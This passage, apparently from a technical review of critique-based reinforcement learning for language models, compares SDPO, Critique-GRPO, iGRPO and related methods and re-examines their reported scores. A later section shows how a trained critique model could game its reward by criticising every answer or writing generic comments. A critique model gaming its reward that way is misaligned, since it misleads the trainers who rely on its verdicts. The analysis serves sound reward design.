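With error output alone, the result was below GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO had trained for 20 more steps. Giving the teacher error output along with a correct program, instead of the program alone, raised the result by 5.7 points. Also showing the teacher the original attempt made the result worse, because the teacher then tended to repeat that attempt.

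Re-scoring individual tokens also helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that all its tokens shared one value as in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. SDPO's lead also depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. The lead was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B SDPO did worse than GRPO.

Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the initial teacher reached only 42.7%, despite needing twice as many generated answers, but this is a weak version of learning from refinements. GOLF nearly tied with SDPO in the tests by Huang and colleagues (47.71% against 47.51%). With four attempts at each of the 131 problems, the difference is about one correct program out of 524. GOLF samples a second group of answers and SDPO doesn't, so SDPO achieved nearly the same result with less sampling. However, SDPO's lead over GRPO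 in those tests was only 3.4 points, less than half of what Hübotter and colleagues found.

The most direct evidence that feedback can teach without a correct answer comes from training on one hard problem at a time. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. On most of the hard problems, the initial teacher's answers were all wrong, so a method that needed a correct refinement would have had nothing to train on at first. SDPO still made progress by moving the policy away from the errors reported so far.

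### Failures on new problems

Solving a problem during training doesn't show that the policy can solve others. The LiveCodeBench scores above come from the training problems, with some of the test cases held back. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table gives the change in accuracy after 200 steps, in points, averaged over four runs.

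| Model | SDPO, training problems with held-back tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO learned the training problems well but didn't improve on new ones, whereas GRPO did with the same small set of about 65 training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead on the training problems at 80 steps, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps.

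They also measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update and the direction that would raise reward on new problems. A small step would raise that reward if the similarity is positive and lower it if the similarity is negative. On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. On the other two models, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive but below GRPO's.

The losses can be larger in maths. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the SDPO teacher a full correct solution. Training then reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO improved accuracy slightly on both.

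Their explanation is that a model rarely expresses doubt when its prompt contains the solution. Without the solution, this model wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 182 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With it, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens and nine such words. Training the policy towards the shorter answers makes it less likely to stop and check a step, which it needs to do when it has no solution to follow. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised ten of these words during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and less accurate, although accuracy fell less than with SDPO.

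The number of training problems mattered too. With up to 128 maths problems, SDPO quickly raised the training score while shortening the answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. This helps explain why SDPO looked so good on 131 coding problems, where the policy trained on the same few tasks repeatedly.

Other papers report similar trouble in maths. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO's score on the base version of Qwen3-8B fell to 0 within 20 steps. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a related method on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering. Answers became shorter, and accuracy on validation problems fell.

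### Does the content of the feedback matter?

In a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher sees a reference solution. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced this solution with one for a different problem, or removed it. They trained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off and tested it in the same mode on three sets of competition problems. It had scored 19.3% on these problems before training.

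| Teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reference solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain came from copying the thinking mode, and the reference solution added nothing. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached much the same conclusion with three sizes of Qwen3 in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every condition tested, including those with a full solution, only the final answer, and an unrelated solution.

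A critique might work better than a solution because it addresses what the policy wrote. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B. Their critiques came from a 32-billion-parameter model that had access to the reference solution, copied the correct steps of each attempt and rewrote the wrong ones. Self-distillation reached 35.8% accuracy with these critiques and 30.6% with reference solutions, compared with 19.7% for GRPO. Both self-distillation runs used a teacher in thinking mode and a policy without it, which could explain much of their lead over GRPO but not the lead of critiques over solutions. However, critiques and solutions were compared on only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint for each method on those same problems.

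The token scores show why the form of a critique matters. When the teacher saw a reference solution, it gave lower probabilities to nearly every token in a correct attempt, because the solution used different wording. A critique that said only "This step is correct" had a similar effect. SDPO measures how likely the teacher is to write the next token, and copying a step into the critique makes its exact wording more likely, while approving the step doesn't. But a critique that copies the good steps and rewrites the bad ones is already close to a refinement, in this case written by a much larger model.

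*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, lists full solutions as harmful to thinking models and execution feedback, such as error messages, as helpful. For the second claim, it cites the original SDPO work, whose coding gains did not carry over to new problems in a later test.

### Information, cost and false critiques

Suppose a critique has 60 tokens and the attempt has 500. The three uses of it compare as follows:

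| | Predicting | Re-scoring | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy trains on | 60 critique tokens | Up to 101 advantages at each of 500 positions | A new answer and its reward |
| Extra computation | A training pass over the attempt and critique | A pass over the attempt, with no sampling | Sampling a new answer and training on it |
| Likely effect of a false critique | The policy learns to make the same false criticism | Correct tokens become less likely | The new answer fails and gets a reward of 0 |

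Re-scoring produces far more numbers, but most are close to zero and all depend on the same 60 tokens of feedback. It is also usually the fastest to run, because a model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text. RLTF-FM's prediction loss needs no new answer either, but Song and colleagues still sampled second answers in their runs for the GRPO part of the objective.

False critiques are the main reason to be cautious about re-scoring. Suppose an attempt at the cos 2θ problem correctly squares the sine but makes an arithmetic error later, and the critique wrongly says the sine should not be squared. A refinement that follows this advice ends in −1/5, and the verifier rejects it. With RLTF-FM, the policy learns a bad critique, but GRPO still rewards answers that square the sine. SDPO lowers the probability of the exponent directly, and its loss contains no reward that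 could correct the mistake.

The coding experiments avoid much of this problem because error messages from a program are rarely false in this way, but critiques written by a language model would still have it. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback may prevent SDPO from learning. They also tried mixing 90% GRPO advantages with 10% SDPO advantages, which puts the verifier's reward back into the update. The mixture did much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, where the teacher is least reliable, and slightly worse on the larger models.

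## Do critiques improve learning beyond scalar rewards?

Methods that train on critiques usually change GRPO in other ways too, such as giving the policy extra attempts, dropping the KL penalty, weighting tokens differently or bringing in a stronger model. A higher score than GRPO's therefore doesn't show which change helped. Critique-GRPO is a good place to start separating their effects, because Zhang and colleagues report results for several partial versions of it.

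In their main experiments, the policy writes seven rollouts per problem. If all seven fail, it refines each one using a critique from GPT-4o, and one refinement, preferably a correct one, joins the group. Training this way raised the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen3-8B on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge by 15.0 points each. Dr. GRPO, which uses no critiques, raised them by 10.6 and 11.2 points. The differences of 4.4 and 3.8 points reflect the combined effect of the critiques and everything added with them.

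### What critiques should do in theory

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that critiques make correct answers far easier to find. Suppose a solution has ten steps with five options at each step, and only one sequence is right. That gives 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sequences, and a reward of 0 rules out only the one just tried. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the policy can fix the steps in order and needs at most about 50 tries. If the critique also gives the right step, about ten are enough. With an indicative critique, which only marks the answer as wrong, the worst case is still about 9.8 million tries.

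The argument assumes that critiques are always right and that the policy always follows them. It is also about finding an answer to one problem, while the tests measure how well the policy answers other problems without a critique. Still, it usefully predicts that step-by-step critiques will help much more than indicative ones.

### Adding the changes one at a time

Zhang and colleagues turned GRPO into Critique-GRPO in four steps on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Each table row includes the changes from the rows above it. Scores are percentages correct, and the average in the last column excludes AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, the two smallest tests.

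| Version | All eight tests | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.18 | 42.5 | 16.7 | 45.04 |
| KL penalty removed | 42.66 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 48.00 |
| One random refinement added | 43.26 | 52.5 | 13.3 | 46.72 |
| Correct refinements preferred | 43.95 | 45.0 | 16.7 | 48.32 |
| Policy shaping added | 47.08 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 49.03 |

Policy shaping brings the largest gain, 3.1 points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that amplifying rare but successful reasoning is crucial. A cumulative table can't show this, because it measures each change only on top of the earlier ones. Shaping acts only on refinements, so it depends on critiques to produce good ones. If critiques alone added one point and the two together added four, the table would show a three-point gain for shaping, although shaping would add nothing without refinements. The 0.6 points for language feedback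 may likewise understate what critiques contribute once shaping is in place.

Measuring each part's contribution would require removing it alone from the full method. The most useful run would keep the shaping and the extra attempts but let the policy refine its failures without a critique.

The row labels are also slightly misleading. The second row's scores match Dr. GRPO's in the main results on all eight tests, so this step probably removes GRPO's two divisions as well as the KL penalty. The gain from preferring correct refinements depends on a ten-point jump on Minerva, to 41.0%, and the other tests don't rise nearly as much. Minerva has 272 problems, and no whole number of correct answers gives 41.0%, so the score may be a misprint.

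### Seventy problems with a quarter of the weight

The average weights all eight tests equally, so AMC 2023, with 40 problems, and AIME 2024, with 30, make up a quarter of it. The other six tests have more than 14,000 questions between them, mostly in MMLU-Pro.

Critique-GRPO solved nine more AMC problems and two more AIME problems than Dr. GRPO. These 11 problems account for 3.65 points of its 4.42-point average lead across eight tests. On the other six tests, its lead averages 1.0 point. The gains were even more concentrated in the first step that uses language feedback, which raised the AMC score by 12.5 points while the other seven scores fell by 1.1 points on average.

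On the larger tests (last column of the table), Critique-GRPO leads GRPO by 4.0 points, but 3.0 of those points were already present before critiques were added. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from changes unrelated to language.

Because the number of questions is limited, each model's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points on all eight tests and 0.9 on the larger six. The standard error of the difference between two models can be up to 1.4 times as large, but is smaller if they tend to fail the same questions. A one-point lead on the six larger tests could easily be chance. The full 4.4-point lead is less likely to be, but these standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

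The evaluation doesn't measure that variation either. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and report scores over three runs. Every AMC score is a whole number of problems out of 40, which would be unlikely if the scores were averages over three separately trained models. The runs were more likely repeated tests of the same model, which give nearly the same answers under greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues describe all differences as significant at p < 0.01, but a two-problem difference on AIME can't reach that level.

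The choice of checkpoint may also have inflated the scores. Zhang and colleagues report the best performance from each reinforcement learning run, and their validation set includes problems from five of the test benchmarks, including AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. This affects GRPO as well, so it doesn't necessarily favour Critique-GRPO, but it makes small differences between the two less reliable.

### Changing only the critique

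Comparing types of critique gives better evidence about the effect of the critique text, because only the text changes while the refinements and shaping stay in place. The comparison includes Dr. GRPO as the version without critiques.

| Critique during training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, eight tests | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, larger six | Qwen3-8B, eight tests | Qwen3-8B, larger six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 42.66 | 48.00 | 64.46 | 63.31 |
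| Indicative | 44.62 | 48.11 | 66.03 | 63.33 |
| Indicative, with the answer | 45.30 | 48.31 | 66.29 | 64.36 |
| Step-by-step, by GPT-4o | 47.08 | 49.03 | 68.26 | 65.04 |

The critique types rank in the same order in all four columns, as one would expect if their content mattered. Step-by-step critiques beat indicative ones by 2.5 and 2.2 points across all eight tests, and by 0.9 and 1.7 points across the six larger tests.

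Training with indicative critiques, which say only "The generated solution is incorrect", gained 2.0 points over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but almost none of that came from the larger tests. When Zhang and colleagues tried these critiques on problems that a trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base had failed four times, the model fixed at least one attempt on 7% of the problems, compared with 55% for step-by-step critiques. The model therefore had few correct refinements to learn from during training with indicative critiques. These seem unlikely to have produced nearly half of the full method's gain, and chance on the small contest tests is a likelier explanation.

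The step-by-step critiques diagnose the policy's attempt and also supply knowledge from a stronger model. In the published example, a problem about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o goes through the attempt, describes the correct method and gives the answer, 7/25. A policy that reads this could improve by following GPT-4o's method without learning anything from its own mistake. One could separate these effects by giving the policy GPT-4o's solution with no comment on the attempt.

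Longer critiques didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues prompted for more detail, the typical critique grew from 683 to 2,079 tokens, and the average score fell from 47.08% to 46.00%. They suggest that the model has trouble finding the important points in a long critique. But a drop of about this size could arise by chance, and one AIME problem accounts for part of it.

They also reversed the critiques' conclusions, so that wrong answers were called correct and right ones incorrect. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, rose sharply and its performance fell. This shows that false critiques can do harm, but not that true ones help. A better control for that would be a well-written critique of some other problem, like the unrelated solutions that Adhinarta and colleagues used in self-distillation.

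Some of these scores may contain copying errors. The run with the long critiques and the run in which Llama-3.1-405B wrote the critiques have identical scores on five of the eight tests. Three versions of Critique-GRPO also score exactly 54.88% on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. This is another reason to give little weight to small differences between versions.

### Critiques from the policy itself

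Most of the benefit of critiques does not seem to come from GPT-4o's knowledge, since it remains when the policy writes the critiques itself. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B critique its own attempts with the reference answer in view. The trained model averaged 68.13%, compared with 68.26% when GPT-4o wrote the critiques. On the six larger tests, both scored 65.0%.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of the method, because it rules out a stronger model as the source of the gain. The policy still had outside help in the form of the reference answer. Without it, the average fell to 66.09%, still 1.6 points above Dr. GRPO. (The paper's table classes both versions as having no external supervision, which is true only of the one without the answer.)

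The best-known result from this experiment is uncertain. In the paper's abstract, the self-critiquing model's gain over GRPO on AIME 2024 is 16.7 points (five problems), and in a figure's caption its score is 66.7%. In both tables of results, it scores 60.0% and GRPO scores 50.0%, a gain of ten points (three problems). The figure shows scores from random sampling and the tables use greedy decoding, which may explain the difference. One of the tables also has another AIME 2024 column, where GRPO scores 53.3% and the gain is 6.7 points (two problems).

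The same table labels its AIME 2025 scores as averages over 32 samples. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. They look more like results from a single attempt at each problem. If so, the self-critiquing model solved 14 problems and GRPO solved 13.

### A rerun with more samples

Huang and colleagues reran Critique-GRPO on two sizes of Qwen3 as a baseline for GOLF. They sampled eight answers to each maths question and averaged the scores, which gives a steadier estimate than one greedy answer.

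| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, Critique-GRPO | 8B, GRPO | 8B, Critique-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.72 | 45.72 | 55.05 | 55.49 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.42 | 35.89 | 38.02 | 37.86 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.85 | 76.14 | 78.61 | 77.58 |
| IFBench | 33.33 | 35.67 | 35.65 | 36.33 |
| IFEval | 84.45 | 85.21 | 84.76 | 85.58 |

The maths gain almost disappears. Critique-GRPO leads by an average of 0.9 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and trails by 0.2 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its largest gain is three points on AIME 2024 with the smaller model, or about one extra problem solved.

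The rerun differs from the original in ways that could matter. Huang and colleagues trained the models with thinking mode off, whereas the original Qwen3-8B results are from thinking mode. Their maths critiques gave only a verdict and the correct answer, so the rerun doesn't test the step-by-step critiques that did best in the original. Their GRPO baseline was also stronger, because they removed the KL penalty and both divisions from all their methods. They also had less reason to tune the critique method, since it was a baseline for their own competing method.

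The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the original experiments, the version of Critique-GRPO with the same type of critique beat Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-8B by one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AMC 2023. A lead that small could easily disappear in a rerun. The rerun does show that telling the policy the right answer after a failure adds little by itself to maths training.

On the two instruction-following tests, IFBench and IFEval, Critique-GRPO outscored GRPO by 0.7 to 2.3 points in all four comparisons. This may be because the critiques on these tests identify which requirement the policy missed, and the reward doesn't. The open-ended chat results support this explanation less, since full critiques by the judge brought Critique-GRPO little or no gain there.

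### Refining without a critique

One can also test the value of critiques by removing them but keeping the second attempt. In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) train a policy to improve its own best draft without written feedback. The policy first writes several drafts of an answer. The trainer adds the highest-scoring draft to the prompt, and the policy writes a new group of answers. GRPO then updates the policy on this second group only, with the draft still in the prompt. At test time, the policy answers the problem once, without a draft.

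In these experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers per problem. iGRPO also sampled eight (four drafts and four refinements) but trained on only half of them. The table gives average scores on six maths tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | iGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B-Base-8K | 41.08 | 43.39 | 45.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.29 | 69.14 | 69.87 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 75.02 | not reported | 76.07 |
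| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.29 | not reported | 73.02 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 76.73 | not reported | 78.00 |

iGRPO gained between 1.1 and 4.0 points over GRPO. On the two models where Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran Critique-GRPO, iGRPO gained about 1.8 times as much without using any critiques. Adding the same drafting stage to two GRPO variants, DAPO and GSPO, raised their averages by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

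The AMC problems affect these averages too. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the AMC score rose from 90% to 95%, a difference of two problems that accounts for over half of iGRPO's 1.6-point gain. On Nemotron-H-8B, the largest contribution comes from GSM8K, a much larger set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 81.9% to 91.3%. These comparisons are less noisy than the greedy ones because AIME scores were averaged over 64 samples per problem and the other scores over eight.

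It's less clear why iGRPO works. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the policy as learning to surpass its best draft, but with rewards of 0 or 1, nothing can score higher than a correct draft. If the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, at least one of its four drafts is right 68% of the time. The policy could then copy the correct draft from its prompt, and if all four refinements are right, the group produces no update. If the policy solves a problem only 2% of the time, there is a correct draft 8% of the time. Otherwise, the policy sees a failed attempt with no explanation of what is wrong. So iGRPO has no special way to solve the problems that critiques are supposed to help with.

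The comparison doesn't show that critiques are useless either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say Critique-GRPO makes the model spend some of its capacity on critiquing, which suggests that the policy wrote its own critiques. Better critiques might have improved learning more. The two methods also train on different prompts, since Critique-GRPO treats its refinements as answers to the problem alone, while iGRPO keeps the draft in the prompt. A direct test would run iGRPO with and without a critique next to the draft and change nothing else.

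A more informative scalar reward can also improve learning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced the verifier with GPT-5, which graded each solution between 0 and 1. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, iGRPO's average rose from 69.87% to 70.81%. This 0.9-point gain is slightly larger than Critique-GRPO's gain over GRPO on the same model. Partial credit lets the trainer pick a nearly correct draft over a much worse one. The stronger model still supplies information, but only through the score, and the policy never reads a critique from it.

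An error in the results makes reinforcement learning look more effective than it was. The reported average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before reinforcement learning is 61.93%, but its six scores average 67.82%. GRPO therefore improved this model by 0.5 points, not 6.4. The error does not affect the gap between GRPO and iGRPO.

### What counts as equal compute

"Equal compute" can refer to the answers the policy generates, the answers it trains on, or the total compute including the critiques. The three main comparisons differ in what they hold equal.

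| Comparison | Answers generated per problem | Answers trained on | Extra cost of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO and GRPO | 7 or 14, against 8 | 8 each | GPT-4o writes them |
| GOLF and GRPO with a larger group | 16 each | 16 each | The judge writes them along with the reward |
| iGRPO and GRPO | 8 each | 4 against 8 | None |

Critique-GRPO generates seven answers per problem, and seven more if all of those fail, while GRPO generates eight. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed to solve about 29% of the training problems in four attempts. At that rate, Critique-GRPO would generate about nine answers per problem on average. Qwen3-8B failed on about 4%, which would bring the average to just over seven. The average is higher early in training, when more groups fail.

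Zhang and colleagues report that their method used 2% more GPU time than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 6.5% more on Qwen3-8B. These figures fit the estimate fairly well, although the paper's pseudocode has the policy refine every rollout, which would mean 14 answers for every problem. Extra sampling by the policy is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain. But the GPU time excludes GPT-4o, which would write nearly 4,800 tokens in seven critiques of typical length. These results don't show whether spending the same money on more GRPO rollouts, or on solutions by GPT-4o, would work as well.

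GOLF's control run on open-ended chat is a more demanding test because GRPO generated as many answers as GOLF. GOLF still led, which supports the method as a whole, including its pooled attempts and refinement training, but doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

Policies trained with GRPO, which learn from scalar rewards on their own fresh answers, did better than policies that learned from critiques through supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, fine-tuning on correct refinements gave an average of 35.2% and fine-tuning on the critiques themselves gave 34.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 4.3 points higher than fine-tuning on refinements. Any benefit from the critiques is therefore much smaller than the benefit of reinforcement learning itself.

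### More attempts and more varied answers

Results with many attempts per problem help show whether a policy has learned to solve new problems or has only become more consistent. Zhang and colleagues gave the self-critiquing version of Qwen3-8B up to 256 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and it stayed ahead of GRPO throughout. This agrees with GOLF's results and suggests that refinements help the policy reach solutions it would otherwise miss. However, the baseline was GRPO rather than Dr. GRPO, so the critiques weren't the only difference, and each test has only 30 problems.

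Zhang and colleagues also found that Critique-GRPO kept the policy's entropy higher than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. They see this as a sign of continued exploration and credit the language feedback. But iGRPO also slowed the fall in entropy, without any language feedback. Entropy dropped from 2.45 to 0.60 in the first 10% of training with GRPO, but was still 0.80 after 15% with iGRPO. Training on second attempts may be enough to produce the effect.

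Higher entropy doesn't guarantee better answers. In another run, Zhang and colleagues had the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base write the refinements for Qwen3-8B. Entropy was higher than with self-critiques, but the average was lower (65.55% vs. 68.13%).

### Familiar tests and other models

The AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 problems were public before Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 came out, so the models may have seen them, with solutions, in their training data. This alone can't explain why one training method beats another, since both start from the same model. But a higher score on these problems could mean that training made it easier for the model to recall solutions it had seen, rather than that its reasoning improved.

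The evidence for critiques is weakest on AIME 2025, which is newer, although it took place shortly before Qwen3's release. The self-critiquing model solved one more problem than GRPO. In the rerun by Huang and colleagues, Critique-GRPO was 0.5 points ahead on the smaller model and 0.2 behind on the larger.

Another possibility is that Qwen models improve after almost any training on maths, for example because they learn to present their final answers in the expected format. A run with random rewards would test this for GRPO, and a run with critiques of unrelated attempts would test it for Critique-GRPO. Results from other model families also help to test it. The table shows Critique-GRPO's lead over GRPO on four models when the critiques came from GPT-4o.

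| Model | Lead on all eight tests | Lead on the larger six |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Llama had the largest lead, and little of it came from the small contest tests. The paper reports this lead as 5.1 points because its Llama averages seem to count the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as a fraction instead of a percentage (0.29 instead of 29.29 for GRPO). So the benefit isn't confined to Qwen, but there is no Dr. GRPO run on Llama, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Base most of the corresponding lead on the larger tests was already there before critiques were added.

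The Nemotron-H-8B results don't have that problem, because none of the methods used a KL penalty and all had the same sampling budget. Critique-GRPO beat GRPO on all six tests, by 2.3 points on average, but iGRPO, which used no critiques, beat Critique-GRPO on all six.

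## Who writes the critiques, and can a trained critique model game its reward?

GPT-4o wrote the critiques in the main Critique-GRPO experiments, but critiques can also come from templates, error messages, smaller models or people. The choice affects the cost of training and how to interpret any improvement, because a policy given a stronger model's critiques may improve simply by learning from that model.

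### What each source costs and contributes

| Source | Main cost | Information the policy lacks | Stronger teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template filled in by a verifier | Almost none | The verdict, sometimes the correct answer | No |
| Program errors and failed tests | Writing tests and running code | What the program did on a given input | No |
| Stronger model | Hundreds of tokens per critique | The model's own knowledge | Yes |
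| The policy itself | Extra sampling | None, unless it sees the reference answer | No |
| Trained critique model | Training it, then running it | Whatever it learned in training | Depends on its training data |
| People | Skilled labour | Their expertise and preferences | Yes, a human one |

The templates in Critique-GRPO are at most 15 tokens long, and they are always right if the answer key is. Step-by-step critiques are less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues tested them on problems that a trained policy kept failing, only 60% were valid, and the rest presumably accepted a wrong answer. Such errors matter more when there is no rule for checking answers, because Critique-GRPO can then take the policy's reward from the critique's verdict.

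They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with critiques from three different models:

| Critique model | Average, all eight tests | Average, larger six |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 41.18 | 45.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 46.79 | 49.19 |
| GPT-4o | 47.08 | 49.03 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 47.98 | 50.09 |

DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to critique maths solutions, has the highest score. It leads GPT-4o by only about a point on either average, which could easily be chance, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The table does suggest that a critique model the same size as the policy can write good enough critiques.

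A small critique model can still pass on outside knowledge. The version of DeepCritic used here, for example, was trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about individual solution steps. The self-critique experiment is therefore better evidence that a stronger teacher isn't essential, at least when the critique writer is given the reference answer. But not every small model is good enough, since MulFeRL got weak results with feedback from Qwen3-1.7B.

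### Training a model to judge and to help

Earlier critique models, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, relied heavily on critiques written by people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a method, CTRL, that uses program execution instead. First, a model that can see the test results writes critiques of programs, and the critique model learns to imitate them. Then, during reinforcement learning, the critique model comments on a program, another model revises the program, and a sandbox tests the revision.

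A critique is meant to help the policy, which is the reason for rewarding a critique model when refinements succeed. In *Critique-RL*, an ICLR paper, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a critique model trained on this reward alone often makes more useful suggestions but remains poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the final answers improve only slightly.

Suppose the policy makes ten attempts, gets six right, and critiques help it fix half of the wrong ones. The result then depends on how the policy responds when a critique wrongly attacks a correct answer.

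| Critique model | Correct verdicts | Right after refinement, if the policy ignores false criticism | Right after refinement, if false criticism spoils a third of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 6 of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Criticises every answer | 4 of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 8 | 8 |

If the policy ignores false criticism, a critique model that criticises everything receives as much reward as one that judges every answer correctly. If the policy sometimes abandons a correct answer in response, the accurate model receives more, but the two careless strategies receive equal reward. GRPO weakens the signal further, because when the policy keeps its correct answer after every critique in a group, all the rewards are equal and training does not correct the false verdicts.

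Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critique model judges each step of an attempt and then the final answer, and earns a rule-based reward for correct judgements. A KL penalty keeps it near its supervised starting point. In the second stage, the model also earns reward when the policy's refinement succeeds, while a regularisation term preserves the accuracy of its verdicts. According to *Critique-RL*, this stage has to avoid making the model too conservative or too aggressive (the first two rows of the table).

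Xi and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-7B as a critique model, without a stronger model to annotate critiques, produced gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. These gains don't measure how much a policy would learn from the model's critiques and retain without them.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, combine both kinds of reward in a single stage. Their policy decides whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic, and a critique model gives each draft a score s of 0, 1 or 2 along with written feedback. The critique model's reward, apart from a point for correct formatting, has two parts:

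| Draft | Reward for the score | Reward if the revision is right | Reward if the revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | s − 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 − s | +1 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues say that giving no reward for feedback without a visible improvement stops the critique model from learning generic comments. But the revision reward is the revision's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the draft's. All the critiques in a GRPO group address the same draft, so the subtracted part is constant and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The advantages are the same as if the trainer had rewarded right revisions without subtracting the draft's correctness. A generic comment on a correct draft does no worse than a useful one if both leave the answer unchanged. Only the reward for the score separately trains the model to judge well.

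### Fitting critiques to one policy

A correct critique can also fail because the policy can't act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on creative writing and research reports, varied the critique model and the revising model separately on WritingBench. The first comparison replaced a small critique model with a larger one while keeping the draft and the revising model fixed. The second replaced the revising model while keeping the draft and the critique fixed. A 120-billion-parameter judge rated the quality of each critique and how closely the revision followed it, and the benchmark's evaluator measured the improvement.

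Larger critique models wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly, but on average the revisions followed those critiques barely more closely and improved barely more. Larger revising models did much better on both measures when given the same critiques. So a critique that a judge rates more highly isn't necessarily more useful to a given policy.

Their reward, TAIScore (targeted actionable improvement score), covers the whole exchange. A judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together, and rates four things before giving a final score from 1 to 10:

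- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the aspect that the critique addressed improved
- whether the critique and revision remain faithful to the original instruction.

Suppose a critique says that a story ends too abruptly, and the policy improves the dialogue without changing the ending. A reward based only on the revision's quality would credit the critique for the better dialogue, but TAIScore should not. GRPO trains the critique model by comparing several critiques of the same draft, so differences between prompts or drafts don't affect the comparison.

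The policy then learns from the revisions through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer is a revision that improved on its draft, and the rejected answer is that draft. Training alternates between the two models because the policy may stop needing advice that helped it early on and may become able to use advice that was once too hard to follow.

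An 8-billion-parameter critique model trained this way led to better results than a 120-billion-parameter model without this training. It also beat versions rewarded only for the quality of the critique or only for the quality of the revision. With alternating training, the Qwen3-8B policy improved from 72.33 to 76.72 on WritingBench. These results support fitting critiques to the policy, but the reward still comes from a language model's judgment, and no program can check whether a story's ending has improved.

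### Why a critique model might give away the solution

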